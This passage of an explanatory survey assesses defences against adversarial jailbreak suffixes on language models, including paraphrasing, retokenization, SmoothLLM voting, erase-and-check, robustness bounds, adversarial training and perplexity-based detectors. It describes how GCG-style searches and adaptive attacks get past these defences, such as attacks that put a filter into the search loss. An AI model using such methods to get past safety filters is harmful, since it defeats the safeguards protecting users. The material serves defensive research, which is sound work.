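On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate to about that of the same request without the suffix. These models therefore seem to refuse harmful requests fairly reliably even when they are reworded, although GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, which also lowers the rate. Alpaca complied with nearly everything, so the suffix could raise its success rate only slightly.

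Paraphrasing lowered the models' performance on ordinary instructions by roughly 10% to 15%. An attacker with access to the paraphraser's weights can also get around this defence. Using Llama 2 as the paraphraser, the researchers found a gibberish string that it "paraphrased" into a ten-token adversarial prompt chosen in advance. Cherepanova and Zou used the same kind of search to make a model write a chosen sentence.

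Another method keeps every letter of the prompt but splits the text into tokens differently, for example "studying" into "study" and "ing". At the setting that worked best, this lowered the suffixes' success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. So the attacks depend partly on how the text is split into tokens.

Splitting plain harmful requests in this way, with no suffix, raised Vicuna's compliance from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues suggest that models learn to refuse normally split requests and are less reliable when the splitting is unusual. The effect is small, but it is unusually clean evidence that refusals weaken on unfamiliar input, because the wording is the same and nobody searched for a split that would defeat the refusal.

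### A vote over altered copies

Gibberish prompts often stop working when a single token changes. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, turned this into a defence:

1. Make several copies of the prompt, and randomly change a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge decide which replies are harmful, and take a majority vote.
4. Return one of the replies that agrees with the majority.

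Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens and each copy alters each token with probability 0.1. The chance that a copy leaves the suffix intact is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. If the suffix works only when intact, and $s$ is the share of copies in which it works, the chance that it wins a vote among $N$ copies is

$$\sum_{k > N/2} \binom{N}{k} s^k (1-s)^{N-k}$$

With $s = 0.12$ and ten copies, this is about 1 in 2,300.

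But some altered suffixes will still work. If each changed token had a 70% chance of breaking the suffix, roughly the figure for Cherepanova and Zou's prompts, the suffix would work in $0.93^{20}$, or 23%, of copies. It would then win the vote about 1.4% of the time.

SmoothLLM itself changes characters, which does more damage. The average attack on Llama 2 was 168 characters long, including a 95-character suffix. Changing 10% of the characters would therefore alter about nine in the suffix.

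Without the defence, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests for Vicuna and 51% for Llama 2. Randomly replacing characters in more than six copies of the prompt and voting over the results cut both rates below 1%. With only two copies and 10% of the characters replaced, the rates fell to 14% for Vicuna and 3% for Llama 2.

Most of the altered suffixes work much less well than the originals, although they are still gibberish and about as strange. This suggests that unfamiliar text alone isn't enough to stop a model from refusing, and that a successful attack needs a particular string, or one of a fairly small set. Safety training may still be weaker on some unfamiliar text, but not on all of it.

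Readable attacks are harder to disrupt in this way. PAIR, for example, uses another language model to rewrite the request in plain language. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, by Ji, Hou and colleagues, instead proposes voting over the model's responses to reworded copies of the prompt that keep its meaning.

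Random changes also make the model less accurate on ordinary requests. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. The system has to run the model once per copy, typically up to 20 times, which is far fewer than the 256,000 runs in a GCG search.

Robey and colleagues suggest avoiding the loss of accuracy by using the copies only for the vote and answering the original prompt if the vote finds no harm. They report that this removes the loss on an instruction-following test without weakening the defence. As printed, though, the rule would also answer an attack whose suffix had stopped working in the copies, so the description is probably incomplete.

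They also prove a guarantee for suffixes that fail exactly when at least $k$ characters change. Real suffixes don't have such a sharp cutoff. Rakotonirina and colleagues, for example, found gibberish tokens that could be replaced by many others and still work. An attacker could also look for suffixes that still work after more changes.

### Erasing tokens and checking the rest

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile the suffix is. Its method, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the prompt and runs a safety filter on what remains. To guard against suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

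If someone adds a suffix of 20 tokens or fewer to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. A filter that catches the plain request will therefore also catch it with any such suffix, including one nobody has found yet. The guarantee doesn't cover requests that the filter misses without a suffix.

The method can also guard against tokens inserted elsewhere, but the number of checks can become very large. If up to 20 tokens in a 30-token prompt may have been inserted anywhere, there are about a billion ways to choose which tokens to remove. The paper describes running time as the method's main limitation.

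Each extra check also gives the filter another chance to flag a harmless prompt by mistake. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would flag 19% of harmless prompts. Cutting a sentence short can also change its meaning. "How to kill the lights in my room?" is harmless, but one of its shortened versions is "How to kill".

### What attacks and proofs can establish

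Erase-and-check covers tokens added to a request. To study replacements and randomised defences, Chen and colleagues estimate upper and lower bounds on worst-case robustness, the share of requests for which no allowed attack works. If an attack breaks 40% of the requests, robustness is at most 60%, but other allowed attacks may work on some of the rest. The share of requests for which every allowed attack is proven to fail gives a lower bound.

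For the upper bounds, they gave their search full access to each defended system and let it add 20 tokens:

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Safety reminder added to the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random token masking, then repair | 86% | 88% | 80% |
| Random token replacement, then repair | 82% | 86% | 82% |
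| SmoothLLM | 62% | 68% | 64% |

The search broke the perplexity filter and the safety reminder on every request. The high robustness figures for the randomised defences are much weaker evidence that those defences are safe, because random changes make the loss noisy and the search may fail even when a working suffix exists. Chen and colleagues expect the true robustness to be much lower, because 20 extra tokens are enough to change what a request means.

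Their search got past SmoothLLM about a third of the time, while Robey and colleagues reported attack success rates below 1%, even for attacks adapted to the defence. Part of the gap may come from the refusal-phrase test, which can count a reply as a successful attack when the model says it can't understand a scrambled prompt.

In a wider test of published defences, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that attackers who adapted to each defence could defeat most of them.

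The lower bounds apply to a detector that judges whether a request is harmful, and not to the chatbot itself. The simplest version makes many copies of a prompt and hides each token with probability $\beta$. Let $g(x)$ be the expected share of copies that the detector flags. If an attacker replaces $d$ tokens to get $x'$, all $d$ replacements are hidden with probability $\beta^d$. In that case, the copy is identical to one made from the original prompt. The proof assumes the worst about every other case, so

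$$g(x') \geq g(x) - (1 - \beta^d)$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the detector flags 99.5% of the copies of a harmful request. After two replacements, the formula guarantees only that the detector flags at least 0.5% of the copies. To use such small guarantees, Chen and colleagues reject a prompt if the detector flags as few as 0.0046% of its copies, about 1 in 22,000.

At that threshold, this version can't guarantee anything beyond four replaced tokens, even with a detector that flags every copy of the original request. $\beta^d$ is 0.001% for five tokens, which is below the threshold, and $10^{-20}$ for 20 tokens.

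In the experiments, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 replacements for a GPT-4o detector that used random replacement instead of masking, and about one for Vicuna. Chen and colleagues also estimated by hand how many tokens one could replace in each request and be sure that it was still harmful. The average was only 2.12, because a few well-chosen replacements can make a harmful request harmless. Better proofs could therefore add little for these short requests if the detector is meant to agree with a person's judgement.

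The suffix test left the first ten tokens of the request fixed, added padding at the end, and applied random changes to everything after those ten tokens. With $\beta = 0.25$ and Llama-3-8B as the detector, the guarantee covered an average of 6.41 replacements there. It applies to replacements, not insertions, so it doesn't cover every six-token suffix. A 20-token suffix written over the padding would replace about three times as many tokens as the guarantee allows.

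Even these numbers depend on the very low threshold. In tests on a few representative settings, the average guarantee for replacements anywhere in the prompt fell to zero when the threshold was raised to 10%. Chen and colleagues chose the low threshold using harmless prompts but didn't independently measure how often it would reject new harmless prompts. Certifying a single request also took a million random copies.

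### When training makes a behaviour rare but not impossible

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) argue that training can't make a model safe if it only makes a behaviour rare. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can bring the behaviour back.

They write the model's distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

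$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

Safety training may make $\alpha$ tiny, but a prompt $s$ changes the balance between the two parts. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the bad part become

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \times \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

This is the same calculation as in the coin example, where each head raised the odds of one coin. If each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds by about $e^b$, the number of sentences needed to give the bad part a weight of $w$ is roughly

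$$n \approx \frac{1}{b}\left[\log\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} + \log\frac{w}{1-w}\right]$$

With $b = 1$ and $\alpha$ at one in a million, a prompt of about 19 sentences gives the bad part a weight of 99%. If training makes $\alpha$ a million times smaller, the prompt needs about 33 sentences, only 14 more. Wolf and colleagues prove similar results, some with stronger assumptions, for models with a fixed safety prompt, for conversations, and for systems that choose the best of several replies.

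The proof requires more than a non-zero probability of the unwanted behaviour, although the claim is often shortened to say that a prompt can bring out any behaviour that has one. A language model gives every possible text some probability, but the theorem applies only if the unwanted behaviour belongs to a distinct part of the mixture whose text is bad on average. The two parts must also stay distinguishable as the prompt gets longer, and the prompt must be able to grow as long as necessary. Real models limit prompt length, and the required prompt could exceed that limit if $\alpha$ is small enough.

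The assumption that the parts stay distinguishable may not hold for chat models. Safety training includes conversations in which a user writes something awful and the assistant refuses. A well-behaved part trained on these also predicts awful text from some users, so more of it is little evidence for the bad part, and the odds in favour of the bad part may stop growing. Wolf and colleagues report early signs of the opposite in Llama models, where reinforcement learning from human feedback seemed to make bad behaviour easier to distinguish, but they leave this for further study.

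The theorem also doesn't explain short gibberish suffixes. The proof builds its prompt from text typical of the bad part, which would usually be readable and may be long. The theorem covers only the model, so a separate filter could still block the prompt or the reply.

### Adversarial training and newer classifiers

Adversarial training adds attacks to a model's training data, each with the desired response. With image classifiers, a program can make each attack in a few steps, but a GCG search can take hours. In 2023, Jain and colleagues therefore used harmful prompts written by people instead of gibberish. After this training, GCG suffixes still worked at least 95% of the time. But the models also complied with 89% to 94% of plain harmful requests, so they had barely learned to refuse. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether a model that reliably refuses harmful requests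 would also resist gibberish.

Chen and colleagues later tested prompt adversarial tuning (PAT), which trains a short protective text to go with the user's prompt without changing the model's weights. PAT kept 82% to 100% of refusals, depending on the model and the search, against suffixes that four GCG-style searches had found on the undefended models. When the search could include the protective text, refusals fell to 0% on Vicuna and Llama 3 and 2% on Llama 2. PAT evidently protects against many existing suffixes, but a new search can find others that still work. Training the model's weights on gibberish might work better, but we can't tell from the PAT results.

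The perplexity filter also did worse when the search included it. Refusal rates with the filter ranged from 24% to 98% against suffixes from the same four searches on the undefended Vicuna, but fell to 0% against the search that included the filter. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot usually can't run a search on the whole system, so filters can still be useful in practice.

Some newer detectors look at where improbable tokens occur in a prompt. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* uses each token's probability and context to locate the adversarial part. This could help detect a short gibberish suffix in a long prompt, which averaging over the whole text would hide.

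Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, start from the problem that fluent attacks can have the same overall perplexity as normal prompts. They measure the model's uncertainty at each token and look for a lasting rise, using a standard method called CUSUM. In its usual form, the method keeps a running total:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k)$$

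Here $z_t$ is how far the uncertainty at token $t$ is above its normal level, and $k$ is a fixed allowance. With $k = 0.5$, a single odd token with $z_t = 4$ raises the total to 3.5, and seven normal tokens bring it back to zero. Ten tokens in a row with $z_t = 1.5$ raise it to 10. The detector can therefore ignore a typo and still react to a suffix that is only slightly odd throughout. An attacker who knows about the detector could add the running total to the loss, so the detector needs the same kind of test that broke the perplexity filter.
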